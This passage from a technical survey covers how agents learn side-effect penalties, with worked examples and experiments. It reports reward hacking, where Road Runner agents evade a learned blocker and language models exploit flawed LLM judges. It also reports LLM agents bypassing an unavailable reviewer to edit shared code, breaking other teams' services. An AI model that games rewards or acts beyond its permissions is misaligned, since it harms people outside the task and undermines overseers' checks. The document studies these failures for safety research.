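where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_safe is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. If λ₀ is 0 and λ_safe is 3, the limit is 16 percent after 100 steps and 6.1 percent after 1,000. The proof makes no assumption about which situations the agent meets, so a distribution shift alone doesn't invalidate it. It does require that every action other than the baseline has a penalty above zero and that the agent finds out whether each step was harmful. If the reports can arrive up to D steps late, the limit rises by D/T. If they can be wrong by a fixed amount, it can rise permanently by that amount.

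The main experiment used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time the most thorough one contained a deliberate security flaw. The least thorough solution, which never contained a planted flaw, was the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers.

| Accepted harm rate | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved |
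|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No overseers | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rates stayed close to their targets, but at the 5 percent target the agent solved only slightly more problems than the baseline and about half as many as it did without overseers.

In another test, the chance of a planted flaw rose from 20 to 80 percent after 100 problems and fell back to 20 percent after 200. With a target of 5 percent, the harm rate in the middle period was 6.1 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for a majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable threshold. The kinds of flaws stayed the same throughout.

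Adjustment also helped in a grid where the agent had to avoid harming animals whose numbers rose and fell with the seasons. Overman and Bayati compared the adjustable version with the fixed-weight penalty from Turner and colleagues' line of work. Both had harm rates of about 23 percent, but the adjustable version earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one earned 62.

A new kind of effect can cause trouble if the overseers' scores for it differ little from the baseline, or not at all. Suppose the robot gains 1 point by crossing a surface instead of waiting. If the scores for crossing a rug differ from the baseline by 2, a weight of 0.5 is enough to stop the robot. If the scores for limestone differ by only 0.01, the weight has to reach 100. Raising it from 0.5 takes about 350 harmful crossings in a row, and by then the robot would refuse almost everything else. If the scores don't differ at all,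 no weight is high enough and the guarantee no longer applies.

The robot also depends on people noticing the stains. If they miss the stains and report every crossing as harmless, λ keeps falling and the robot becomes less cautious.

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average harm over all steps, not each kind of harm. Suppose one step in 50 crosses limestone and stains it, and the robot does no other harm. Its harm rate is 2 percent, below the accepted 5 percent, so λ falls over time and the robot can stain the limestone every time it crosses. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

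## When the agent's own optimization finds the penalty's errors

A learned penalty that catches 99 percent of harmful actions can still let a robot do harm on every trip, because the robot chooses the plan with the best score, and a harmful plan that the penalty misses often scores better than any safe one.

Suppose a large building has 1,000 shortcuts, each of which would damage something. A shortcut takes 10 moves and the only safe route takes 14. Each move costs 1 point, and the correct penalty for every shortcut is 10. The learned penalty misses 1 percent of the shortcuts and gives them a penalty of 0:

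| Plan | Number of plans | Cost of moves | Learned penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut that the penalty catches | 990 | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| Safe route | 1 | 14 | 0 | −14 |
| Shortcut that the penalty misses | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The planner takes one of the ten missed shortcuts on every trip, so the robot would cause damage each time, even though testing the penalty on randomly drawn shortcuts would give an error rate of 1 percent.

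A planner that considers more shortcuts is more likely to find one the penalty misses, even if the penalty stays the same. If the penalty has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each shortcut, a planner that considers n shortcuts finds at least one missed shortcut with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 percent for 10 shortcuts, 63 percent for 100, and almost 100 percent for 1,000.

Only some errors matter in this way. If a missed shortcut took 20 moves, the planner would have no reason to choose it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough, because a learned reward also has to be reliable on the behavior that optimization produces. The rewards that Tien and colleagues tested had high held-out accuracy but weren't reliable on that behavior.

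Feedback that only ranks outcomes makes serious errors more likely. A person who ranks a scuffed floor, a stained rug and a flooded kitchen from mild to severe gives the same ranking whether the flood is 3 or 300 times as bad as the scuff. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) warns that costs learned from comparisons can therefore be too low on average when a few outcomes have extremely high costs. If the true cost of a flood is 300 and the learned cost is 3, a route with a 1 percent chance of a flood has an expected cost of 0.03 instead of 3, and a robot would take it to save a single move.

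### The Atari blocker experiments

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, observed an agent finding such an error during training. They used a *blocker*, a classifier that learns from human interventions and stops actions it predicts to be harmful. The agents played three Atari video games, and the researchers decided what would count as a catastrophe in each:

- In Pong, the agent moved its paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
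- In Space Invaders, it shot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it lost a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame and stopped the agent just before each catastrophe. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained the blocker on the person's decisions and set it to block actions even when its estimate of the danger was fairly low. It replaced the person for the next 12 to 24 hours.

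The agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain points by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found another way to die, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The blocker probably misclassified this position because it looked different from the others. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

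The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. This is a large improvement for little work, but at the new rate the agent would still die about 1,600 times in another 16 million frames.

Relabelling may help less each time. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows this kind of failure but brings smaller gains each round.

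The Pong blocker worked much better, even with agents it hadn't learned from. Saunders and colleagues tried it on agents with different networks and a different learning algorithm, and on one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents could still master the game.

The forbidden area in Pong is a fixed strip of the screen, and 120 labelled catastrophes were enough to learn it. An agent can enter the strip only by moving its paddle near the bottom, so even one that keeps trying has no unusual-looking way in. Deaths in Road Runner are much more varied. Ordinary Pong also gives no points for entering the strip, whereas dying in Road Runner did earn points, so training reinforced any death that the blocker missed. Mistaken labels made such misses more likely. Because the games differ in all these respects, we can't tell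 from the experiments how much each one mattered.

In Space Invaders, the oversight itself nearly caused a gap in coverage. After the person stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough labels this way would have taken 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

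Some agents received the penalties but were no longer blocked after the initial period of human oversight. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain, but the agent kept partly forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30 percent. A blocker prevents harm from such forgetting because it checks every action.

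### Which errors a training agent finds

A planner that compares every route immediately finds a shortcut that the penalty misses. An agent that learns by trial and error has to find it by chance first, which helps explain why the failure in Road Runner took 16 million frames to appear. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which error such an agent exploits first. They trained a small language model on maths problems, and the only reward was the verdict of another language model acting as judge. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, which the researchers sorted into 14 types.

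For each type, they calculated its *exposure* before training:

exposure = how often the model gives the answer × how often the judge accepts it

The model exploited the judge in 12 main runs. The type it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the type the judge accepted most often in only six.

Suppose a robot tries crossing limestone on 4 percent of its trips, and the penalty misses half of these crossings. It tries crossing marble on 0.5 percent of its trips, and the penalty misses 90 percent of those. The robot therefore crosses limestone unpenalized on 2 percent of its trips and marble on 0.45 percent, so it would probably learn to cross limestone before marble, although the penalty is worse at judging marble.

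Correcting the limestone error might only lead the robot to exploit an error about marble instead. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the type of answer that the model had exploited first, and it exploited another type only 10 and 20 training steps later than before. Higher accuracy did not reliably prevent exploitation either. A judge that was 97.9 percent accurate was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while one that was 93.3 percent accurate was exploited in one of three.

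The model exploited the judges only on hard problems. When few honest answers earn a reward, each worthless answer that earns one influences training more. Similarly, a robot might be more likely to learn a harmful shortcut in a room where the safe route is hard to find.

These results come from one small model, and the researchers had to train it to give the worthless answers more often than it naturally would. Without this, it didn't exploit the judge within 300 training steps.

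The pattern of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to an accurate checker of arithmetic answers. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning, because the model couldn't learn to cause them. When the checker consistently accepted a certain kind of wrong answer, performance often stopped improving or collapsed. In one test, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. Accepting errors in only one direction produced fewer errors at the start but worse final results, because training pushed the model's answers in that direction.

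They also found that using an accurate checker on every tenth training step mostly fixed the cases where performance had stopped improving, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Occasional inspections of a robot's work may therefore be too infrequent if the penalty has an error that the robot can easily exploit.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also concluded that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They suspect that tests on fixed sets of answers understate how many exploitable errors a model encounters during training, but say nobody has measured this directly.

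A judge's measured accuracy may be too high if designers test it on the cases they used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 80 percent of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Robots can learn unwanted side effects this way while they get better at their task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. A learned model called Robometer supplied the reward for each attempt. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

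The table gives the change after training, in percentage points:

| Source of the reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer | Opened the wrong drawer, with or without the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Robometer looked good on success rate alone, but after training with it, a real robot arm opened the wrong drawer in 24 percent of trials, compared with 8 percent before that training and 10 percent after training with the simulator's record.

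Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share · e^(score/β)

A smaller β means stronger optimization. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17 percent of attempts, with an average score of 0.64, and opened the wrong drawer in 14 percent, with an average score of 0.61. The other attempts averaged about 0.18. If we give every attempt its group's average score and set β to 0.5, successes rise to 30 percent and wrong drawers to 23 percent. Wrong drawers become more common even though successes score higher, because both replace low-scoring attempts.

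This suggests a test that designers can run before training. They let the untrained robot make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and check whether the harmful ones score above the average of the attempts they could replace. In a second task, stacking one of two cubes, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would lead to mistakes. The robot stacked the wrong cube in 69 percent of attempts in that arrangement, up from 20 percent, and never did so in the other two. The test needs some harmful attempts to label, so it could miss a harm that the untrained robot almost never causes.

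To fix this, they copied the final scene in the simulator, put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and scored the new picture with Robometer. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points, while successes rose by 14.1. A stricter rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

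The remedy stops the robot from earning credit for side effects but doesn't penalize them. If the robot dirtied a rug on its way to the drawer, the rug would be clean again in the picture that Robometer scored.

### Penalties that a program can check

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) recommend avoiding learned penalties where possible. They instead use fixed rules that a program can check, such as a ban on destructive commands or a requirement to read a file before changing it. The agent receives a penalty for breaking a rule, a small credit for following one, and a separate reward for finishing the task.

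In one test, a language model working through a computer's command line broke 0.66 rules per task when trained with a penalty of this kind, compared with 3.71 when training rewarded only the result. It also took about three times as many useful actions, so it didn't break fewer rules just by doing less. But it finished only about a tenth of the tasks with either kind of training, so we can't tell from this test how well the rules would work with a capable agent.

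A penalty without a task reward leads to inaction. In a theorem-proving test, Li and Shi penalized the model for invalid proof steps and gave it no reward for finishing. Its success rate fell to nearly zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid invalid steps is to attempt no steps at all.

The same thing can happen with a task reward if the agent never earns it. Suppose a robot fails at a delivery four times, with penalties of 3, 2, 1 and, when it stands still, 0. Many current training methods compare each attempt with the average of its group, which here is a penalty of 1.5, so standing still scores best. To avoid this, Li and Shi add a few demonstrations of the task done properly and give credit for following the rules.

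They argue that replacing fixed rules with a learned judge only leads the agent to game the judge instead. In their main comparison, however, the problem was false denies, where the judge flagged harmless actions. The judge was the language model itself, and it caught every violation, so there were no missed violations to exploit. Training with this judge left 0.94 violations per task and no successes, compared with 0.38 violations and a 33 percent success rate with the fixed rules. The 33 percent rate varied so much across runs that it is consistent with one perfect run and two complete failures.

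Fixed rules have errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test whose checker verified only the final labels. One model learned to list the labels instead of working out the rule behind them, and did so on up to 74 percent of the hard problems. Similarly, a ban on the command that deletes a database wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting every entry.

Some things people want are also hard to express as rules. In a simulated airline help desk, Li and Shi found that rules about looking up a booking before changing it, or about which tickets can't be changed, did no better on average than rewarding the result alone. The rules covered which changes were allowed, but not which one the customer wanted.

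On a household robot, fixed rules would usually depend on a learned object detector, as whitelists do, and the planner could exploit the detector's mistakes just as it could exploit a learned penalty's. Designers could still use fixed rules for the harms they can list and a learned penalty for the rest. Most of the remaining harmful shortcuts would then be ones that only the learned penalty could catch, so designers would need to test the penalty on the plans the robot chooses.

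## Side effects on things the agent does not perceive or represent

Testing a robot's chosen plans may show that it keeps dirtying rugs, but retraining the penalty won't fix this if the robot's state doesn't record what is on the floor. An effect can be missing from the state in three ways. The sensor may not detect the thing affected. A laser scanner measures shape but not colour, so it may not distinguish a thin rug from the boards around it. The representation may leave out something the sensor detected, as when a camera records the rug but the designer passes on only the robot's position and whether it is pushing the box. Or the effect may occur later or somewhere else. Water from a leaking box could come through the ceiling of the flat below an hour after the robot has left.

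The remedy depends on the cause. If the camera already records the rug, a designer can add a feature for it. The robot with the laser scanner needs another sensor or a person's help. No sensor on either robot would detect the leak downstairs, so somebody there has to report it.

### One penalty for two kinds of floor

Suppose rugs cover 30 percent of the floor. Pushing the box over a rug cell has a penalty of 10, and pushing it over boards has none. Without a floor feature, the fitted function predicts the average for every push:

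0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 0 = 3

A penalty of about 3 is 7 too low on every rug cell and 3 too high on the boards. After 10,000 randomly placed labels, the standard error of the estimated average (how far it is likely to be from the true average) is about 0.05. Several networks trained on these labels would all predict about 3, and a cautious penalty two standard errors above the average would be only 3.1. Another 10,000 labels would reduce the standard error to about 0.03, but the penalty on the rug would still be 7 too low.

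The learned penalty can even make the rug more attractive. Suppose the robot pushes the box either straight across, with four of its 10 moves over the rug, or along a detour of 14 moves over boards:

| Route | Learned penalty | True penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 30 | 40 |
| Detour | 42 | 0 |

The individual labels vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 4.6. A designer could make the robot more cautious by using that figure instead of the standard error, but the robot would then be equally cautious about every push, and the detour has more pushes.

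The average penalty of 3 is also specific to this house. In a house where rugs cover 60 percent of the floor, it would be 6, and the robot could not tell the two houses apart from its state. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using an expected penalty of this kind when one of the agent's states corresponds to several real situations. That could help a robot decide whether to push the box, but not where to push it.

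Software agents can have the same problem. In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) studied a tutoring agent that records what each student has mastered. Logging a learning event is correct when a student hands in new work. Logging one during an explanation wrongly changes the student's record, and logging one for work already on file counts that work twice. A penalty based only on the operation would have to average over these cases.

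In 180 trials with the language model Qwen3.8-27B, 169 passed a check of the teaching content, but 77 of those failed because of unauthorized changes, skipped steps or other side effects. To detect these failures, the researchers saved the state of the workspace before and after every operation and used a program to compare the saved states. Any serious violation reduced the reward for the whole session to zero. After training, failures of required state checks fell from 63 to 1.

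The trained agent passed all 30 trials in which it had to explain something without changing the record, but only 12 of the 30 in which it had to give feedback on a student's work and update the record selectively. The method also requires copying the whole workspace, which isn't possible with a physical space such as a house.

### Removing the features that matter

To test what happens when relevant features are missing, Saisubramanian and colleagues reran their box-pushing and driving problems with surface type, puddles and pedestrians left out of the agents' state representation. The agents did not need these features for their tasks. The box-pushing robot's penalty could then depend only on whether it was pushing the box, and the car's only on its speed, so each learned function had just two possible inputs.

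The agents became worse at avoiding side effects in both problems, whether they learned from people or by exploring. In box-pushing, this is because the robot has to push the box to finish the task, and a penalty on pushing doesn't favour a route without side effects. The car could avoid every splash by driving slowly all the way, but it is allowed only a limited delay. That might be enough to slow down at every puddle, but the car can't tell where the puddles are.

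### Optimizing a reward that leaves something out

When a reward leaves something out, an agent can do more damage as it gets better at maximizing that reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, the omission eventually leaves people worse off than when the agent started. Their result covers things missing from the reward, whether or not the agent can perceive them.

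In their model, a state s has L attributes that a person values, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. The reward mentions only J attributes, where J is less than L. All the attributes draw on shared resources, represented by a constraint

C(s) ≤ 0

where C rises with every attribute. Once the resources are used up, the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The reward mentions only the first two. Suppose these start at 2 each and the omitted ones at 6.8 each, and no attribute can fall below zero:

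| Stage | Rewarded attributes | Omitted attributes | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 each | 6.8 each | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward and the utility rise together until the middle stage, so a designer who stopped testing there would see nothing wrong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. This may not matter if the lowest value is tolerable. Their main theorem is that utility eventually falls below any chosen level if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough and, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Compactness here roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If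 the compactness condition fails, the agent can maximize at least one incomplete reward without causing unlimited loss of utility.

The theorem assumes that goals compete for shared resources, which is not true of every side effect. A fast route and a clean rug compete if the shortest path crosses the rug. But dirtying a rug in the next room saves no time, so the robot has no reason to do it, although it might by accident. The theorem is also about the long run, and doesn't predict how soon the damage will start.

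One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is for the agent to hold constant every attribute the reward omits. If the reward correctly values the other attributes, any gain in reward is then a real gain. Zhang and colleagues' method of locking features is similar, but it can't protect the rug if the robot has no feature for the floor.

Alternatively, a person can check the state regularly and change the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. In the example, the original reward is good until all four attributes reach 5, and then the person should stop the system or change the reward. This works if the agent changes the world slowly enough between checks and doesn't waste resources. If it might sacrifice a lot of diversity for almost no revenue, only switching it off immediately guarantees against a loss.

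The person also has to notice the damage. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that people may not observe everything an agent did, and may be unable to work out the features that matter even when they do. A person who doesn't see a stain will probably label the push that caused it as harmless. If this happens consistently, the labels won't contradict each other, so checking them for inconsistencies won't reveal the error.

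### Contradictory labels and blind spots

When labels contradict each other, a missing feature may be the reason. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) built a method around this idea in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, defining a *blind spot* as a state where the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state. For example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances doesn't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

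If the labels are reliable, a single objection proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of approvals can rule this out. For example, if an ambulance is present in 1 percent of the situations that look the same to the agent, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 random labels will include none with an ambulance.

The method combines the labels for each state, using an algorithm that also estimates how noisy they are. It then trains a random forest to predict blind spots in unlabelled states. This assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent does have. For example, a car with no feature for ambulances may still have one for vehicle size. If a robot's only features are its coordinates, the predictions won't carry over to another house.

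Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games with a simulated judge. In the first, the agent catches falling fruit, and some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is harmful, but the agent's state representation does not include the kind of fruit. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most warnings are correct and the method finds most blind spots. With a lenient judge, who objected only to serious mistakes, the score on unlabelled states was 0.70 when the judge labelled random states and 0.52 when the judge corrected the agent during play. With demonstrations, the score was 0.27, because a demonstrator who can recognize harmful fruit avoids it.

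In the second game, a bird has to fly low near copper pipes but can't distinguish copper from steel. At predicted blind spots, the agent asked for the right action. The results with a lenient judge were:

| When the agent asked | Average reward | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Blind spots learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Blind spots learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
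| Blind spots learned from demonstrations, with a review of each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

Without a review, the agent treated every state where its action differed from the demonstrator's as a possible blind spot, so it often asked for help. The review cleared many of these states because the agent's actions in them were acceptable. The agent then flew high without asking and reached dangerous states that no demonstration had covered. More accurate labels therefore led to worse behaviour, because they removed warnings and added no information about the dangerous states.

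Contradictory labels may also come from mistakes or disagreements. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) uses an actor's behaviour to infer what the actor can't observe. When 30 percent of the actor's moves were random, a version of the method that ignored randomness wrongly counted some of those moves as evidence of additional blind spots. Estimating the noise level too made the results more accurate, although the noise level was harder to infer than the blind spots.

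Designers of a household robot could show people the same recordings twice. If people object to the same pushes both times, those pushes probably do differ from the others. If their answers change at random, more labels or clearer instructions may be enough.

### Teaching the agent a new feature

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a robot arm that estimates how well its existing features explain a person's correction. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot adjusts the weights of those features as usual. Otherwise, it asks the person to teach it a new feature.

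The person does this with a *feature trace*, a movement from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. In an example from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a person who wants the arm to keep a mug away from a laptop could move the arm from above the laptop to a position well clear of it. The method assumes that the feature decreases steadily from about 1 to about 0 along the trace. A trace with 20 positions therefore gives 190 comparisons between pairs of positions, and the robot learns a function that fits them.

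In the 2022 experiments, the researchers collected 20 traces for most features and 40 for the more complex ones, such as whether the arm was between two objects. They tested the learned features at many positions far from the traces, because a planner would have little use for a feature that worked only along the demonstrated path.

This can fix a representation that omits the rug, provided the raw sensor data differs between the rug and the boards. If the robot's only sensor gives identical readings for both, no number of traces will help.

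People can also describe a missing feature in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to edit a robot's features after a spoken correction. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover other electronic devices, and remove a feature that no longer seems relevant, such as the position of a bowl. The language model writes code to calculate the new feature, and the robot learns each feature's weight from demonstrations.

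FLEX earned consistently higher rewards than the other editing methods in the study. In a grid test, one of those methods, which could only add features, matched the best possible behaviour when the only problem was a missing feature, but scored 0.59 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) when an existing feature was too narrow.

FLEX broadens features using text descriptions of the objects, so it still depends on what those descriptions include. Removing features is also risky, because if the language model classifies floor type as irrelevant to the current task, the rug and the boards become indistinguishable again.

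A robot that asks better questions may still not discover that a feature is missing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes a way to resolve features that earlier feedback left unclear, but it assumes the robot already has a list of candidate features. If floor type isn't on the list, the robot can't ask about it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem how to recognize that a representation can't express what a person is trying to teach.

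### Changing the room instead of the robot

A person who knows that a robot will dirty the rug can cover the rug. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) develops this idea into a method that doesn't require the agent to learn what people object to.

The agent shows the person some examples of how it plans to do the task. The person estimates the harm and chooses the change to the environment with the highest value:

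value = reduction in penalty − cost of the change

The agent then plans again. The method keeps the change only if the agent can still finish the task within the allowed slack and the harm has decreased. Otherwise, the person tries another change.

Suppose the robot pushes the box over four cells of a 12-cell rug, with a penalty of 5 per cell. In the paper's simulation, covering the rug costs 0.2 per cell and removing it costs 0.4. Either change would avoid the total penalty of 20, so covering the rug has a value of 20 − 2.4 = 17.6 and removing it has a value of 20 − 4.8 = 15.2. The person would therefore choose to cover it.

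Covering the rug doesn't alter the robot's route, because its plan doesn't depend on the floor. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that this holds for any change that affects only features the agent's plan doesn't use. A limited representation helps here, since the person can change whatever the robot ignores without disrupting its task.

The researchers considered 24 changes in the box-pushing problem. After seeing at most five examples of the robot's behaviour, the simulated person found a change that prevented all side effects without slowing the robot down. Approving or disapproving individual actions did no better than leaving the robot alone, unless the robot generalized from this feedback, because it often replaced a disapproved action with one that was just as bad. Covering the rug also works where every route crosses it, a case no penalty can fix.

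Saisubramanian and Zilberstein ran two online surveys, each with 180 valid responses, to find out whether people would make such changes. For a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning, 74 percent of respondents were willing to put up a protective sheet. For a self-driving car that drives too fast over potholes, 92.5 percent were willing to install a sensor that detects them and limits the car's speed.

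Fewer respondents would pay for the remedies than would use them. About 48 percent of all respondents would buy the sheet for $10 (64 percent of those who would use it), and about 57 percent would pay $50 for the sensor (62 percent of those who would install it). These are stated intentions about two inexpensive remedies, so they are weak evidence of whether people would rearrange their homes every time a robot got a new task.

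Someone also has to notice the problem and know how to fix it. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) warn that a permanent change may interfere with other tasks or cause new side effects. They designed the method for harms that are not safety-critical, so it would be a poor way to protect people from the car in the ambulance example.

### Effects on people and teams who are absent

Some side effects appear after the robot has gone, and a precaution like covering a rug doesn't protect anyone from them. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise describe a simulated truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. The truck reaches the factory without trouble, but the oil later blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon.

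The model in this example records which cells contain oil and which places the animals may want to reach. A planner can therefore find a better plan, in which the truck cleans a few cells. Without a variable for oil, the model couldn't represent the problem. Klassen and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models learned from data may have large enough vocabularies to include such effects, even when whoever sets the goal doesn't think to mention them.

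Software agents can likewise harm teams outside the conversation. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each agent could edit its own files but needed a reviewer's help to change the other's. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often edited their own files to help the other agent, and some of these edits broke absent teams' services.

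For example, one agent needed to process 1,000 records per page. The other agent raised a shared limit from 100 to 1,000, which changed the limit for every service that used it. A separate setting for the first agent would have solved the problem without affecting other services. The tests that the agents could run still passed after such harmful edits, so neither agent could see the damage. A penalty learned only from these two agents' approval would not have penalized the edit.

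In each trap task, the obvious edit harmed an absent team, but a safe alternative existed. Across four models, 43.7 percent of completed favours on these tasks did harm. The rate ranged from almost zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 75 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash in one condition.

They then tried three ways of reducing the harm with GPT-6 Luna. One penalized harmful favours and told the agents about the harm. Another reported failures in the absent teams' tests together with the files that had changed in the last round. The third identified the exact edit responsible. In the table, multiplying the first two percentages gives the third:

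| Feedback | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty and information about harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Failures and recently changed files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Failures and the responsible edit | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty reduced harm partly because the agents helped each other less. In one case, an agent had no objection to a safe edit but didn't make it. When the agents had information about the responsible edit and no penalty, harm fell by nearly as much and they helped each other more often.

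The agents appear to have applied the lessons to new tasks. For example, one agent in the penalty condition asked for a larger share of a message queue and proposed raising the total capacity so that other services wouldn't slow down. It said it was avoiding a fault from an earlier task, and the other agent made both changes. But all the tasks in a run came from the same codebase, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lessons would carry over to an unfamiliar codebase.

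The feedback also arrived only after an edit had broken something, and it relied on tests of the absent teams' services. If no test covered the broken behaviour, the agents would have received no warning.

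## When to ask a person and when to act or hold back

Feedback that arrives after the damage helps only with later cases. An agent that is unsure about an effect could instead ask someone before causing it, but each question takes that person's time. The agent therefore has to choose between acting, holding back and asking.

### What a question is worth

Suppose an action brings a benefit B and has a probability p of causing harm H. A query costs c, and the person always answers correctly, so after asking, the agent goes ahead only if the action is harmless:

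| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act | B − pH |
| Hold back | 0 |
| Ask | (1 − p)B − c |

Asking is better than acting when p, the chance of harm, is above c / (H − B), and better than holding back when p is below 1 − c / B. Suppose crossing the sheepskin saves 2 points (B), ruining it loses 50 (H), and asking a question loses 1 (c). Asking is best when the chance of harm is between about 2 and 50 percent. Below that range the robot should cross, and above it the robot should go around without asking, because the answer would probably be no.

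If the robot can't ask anyone, it should cross when the chance of harm is below 4 percent. Asking helps most at exactly 4 percent, where crossing and going around both have an expected value of 0 points and asking has an expected value of 0.92. If asking reduced the score by more than 1.92 points, it would never be the best choice.

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of p. If the robot puts the chance of harm at 1 percent, it crosses and expects to gain 1.5 points. If the real chance is 30 percent, crossing loses 13 points on average, while asking would have gained 0.4, so the mistake leaves the robot 13.4 points worse off on average. A robot that makes the opposite mistake, estimating 30 percent when the real chance is 1 percent, asks an unnecessary question and loses only about half a point. An agent that asks only when its networks disagree would make the first, larger mistake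 on the limestone, where all five networks agreed and were wrong.

A question is worth more if the answer applies to later cases too. If the robot expects to cross the sheepskin ten times and each crossing could do fresh damage, one question is worth 10(1 − p)B − c. The range of harm probabilities for which asking is best then widens to between 0.2 and 95 percent. At a 60 percent chance of harm, for example, asking about one crossing loses 0.2 points on average, while asking about all ten gains 7.

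The agent can also apply an answer too widely. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells a language-model agent to delete a to-do file. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user replies, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent then saves a note that this user prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts. Later, the agent has to cancel a duplicate appointment and could compare the two records first. The user's impatience about a to-do file is little evidence that they would want the agent to skip that check.

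### Guarantees for an agent with a mentor

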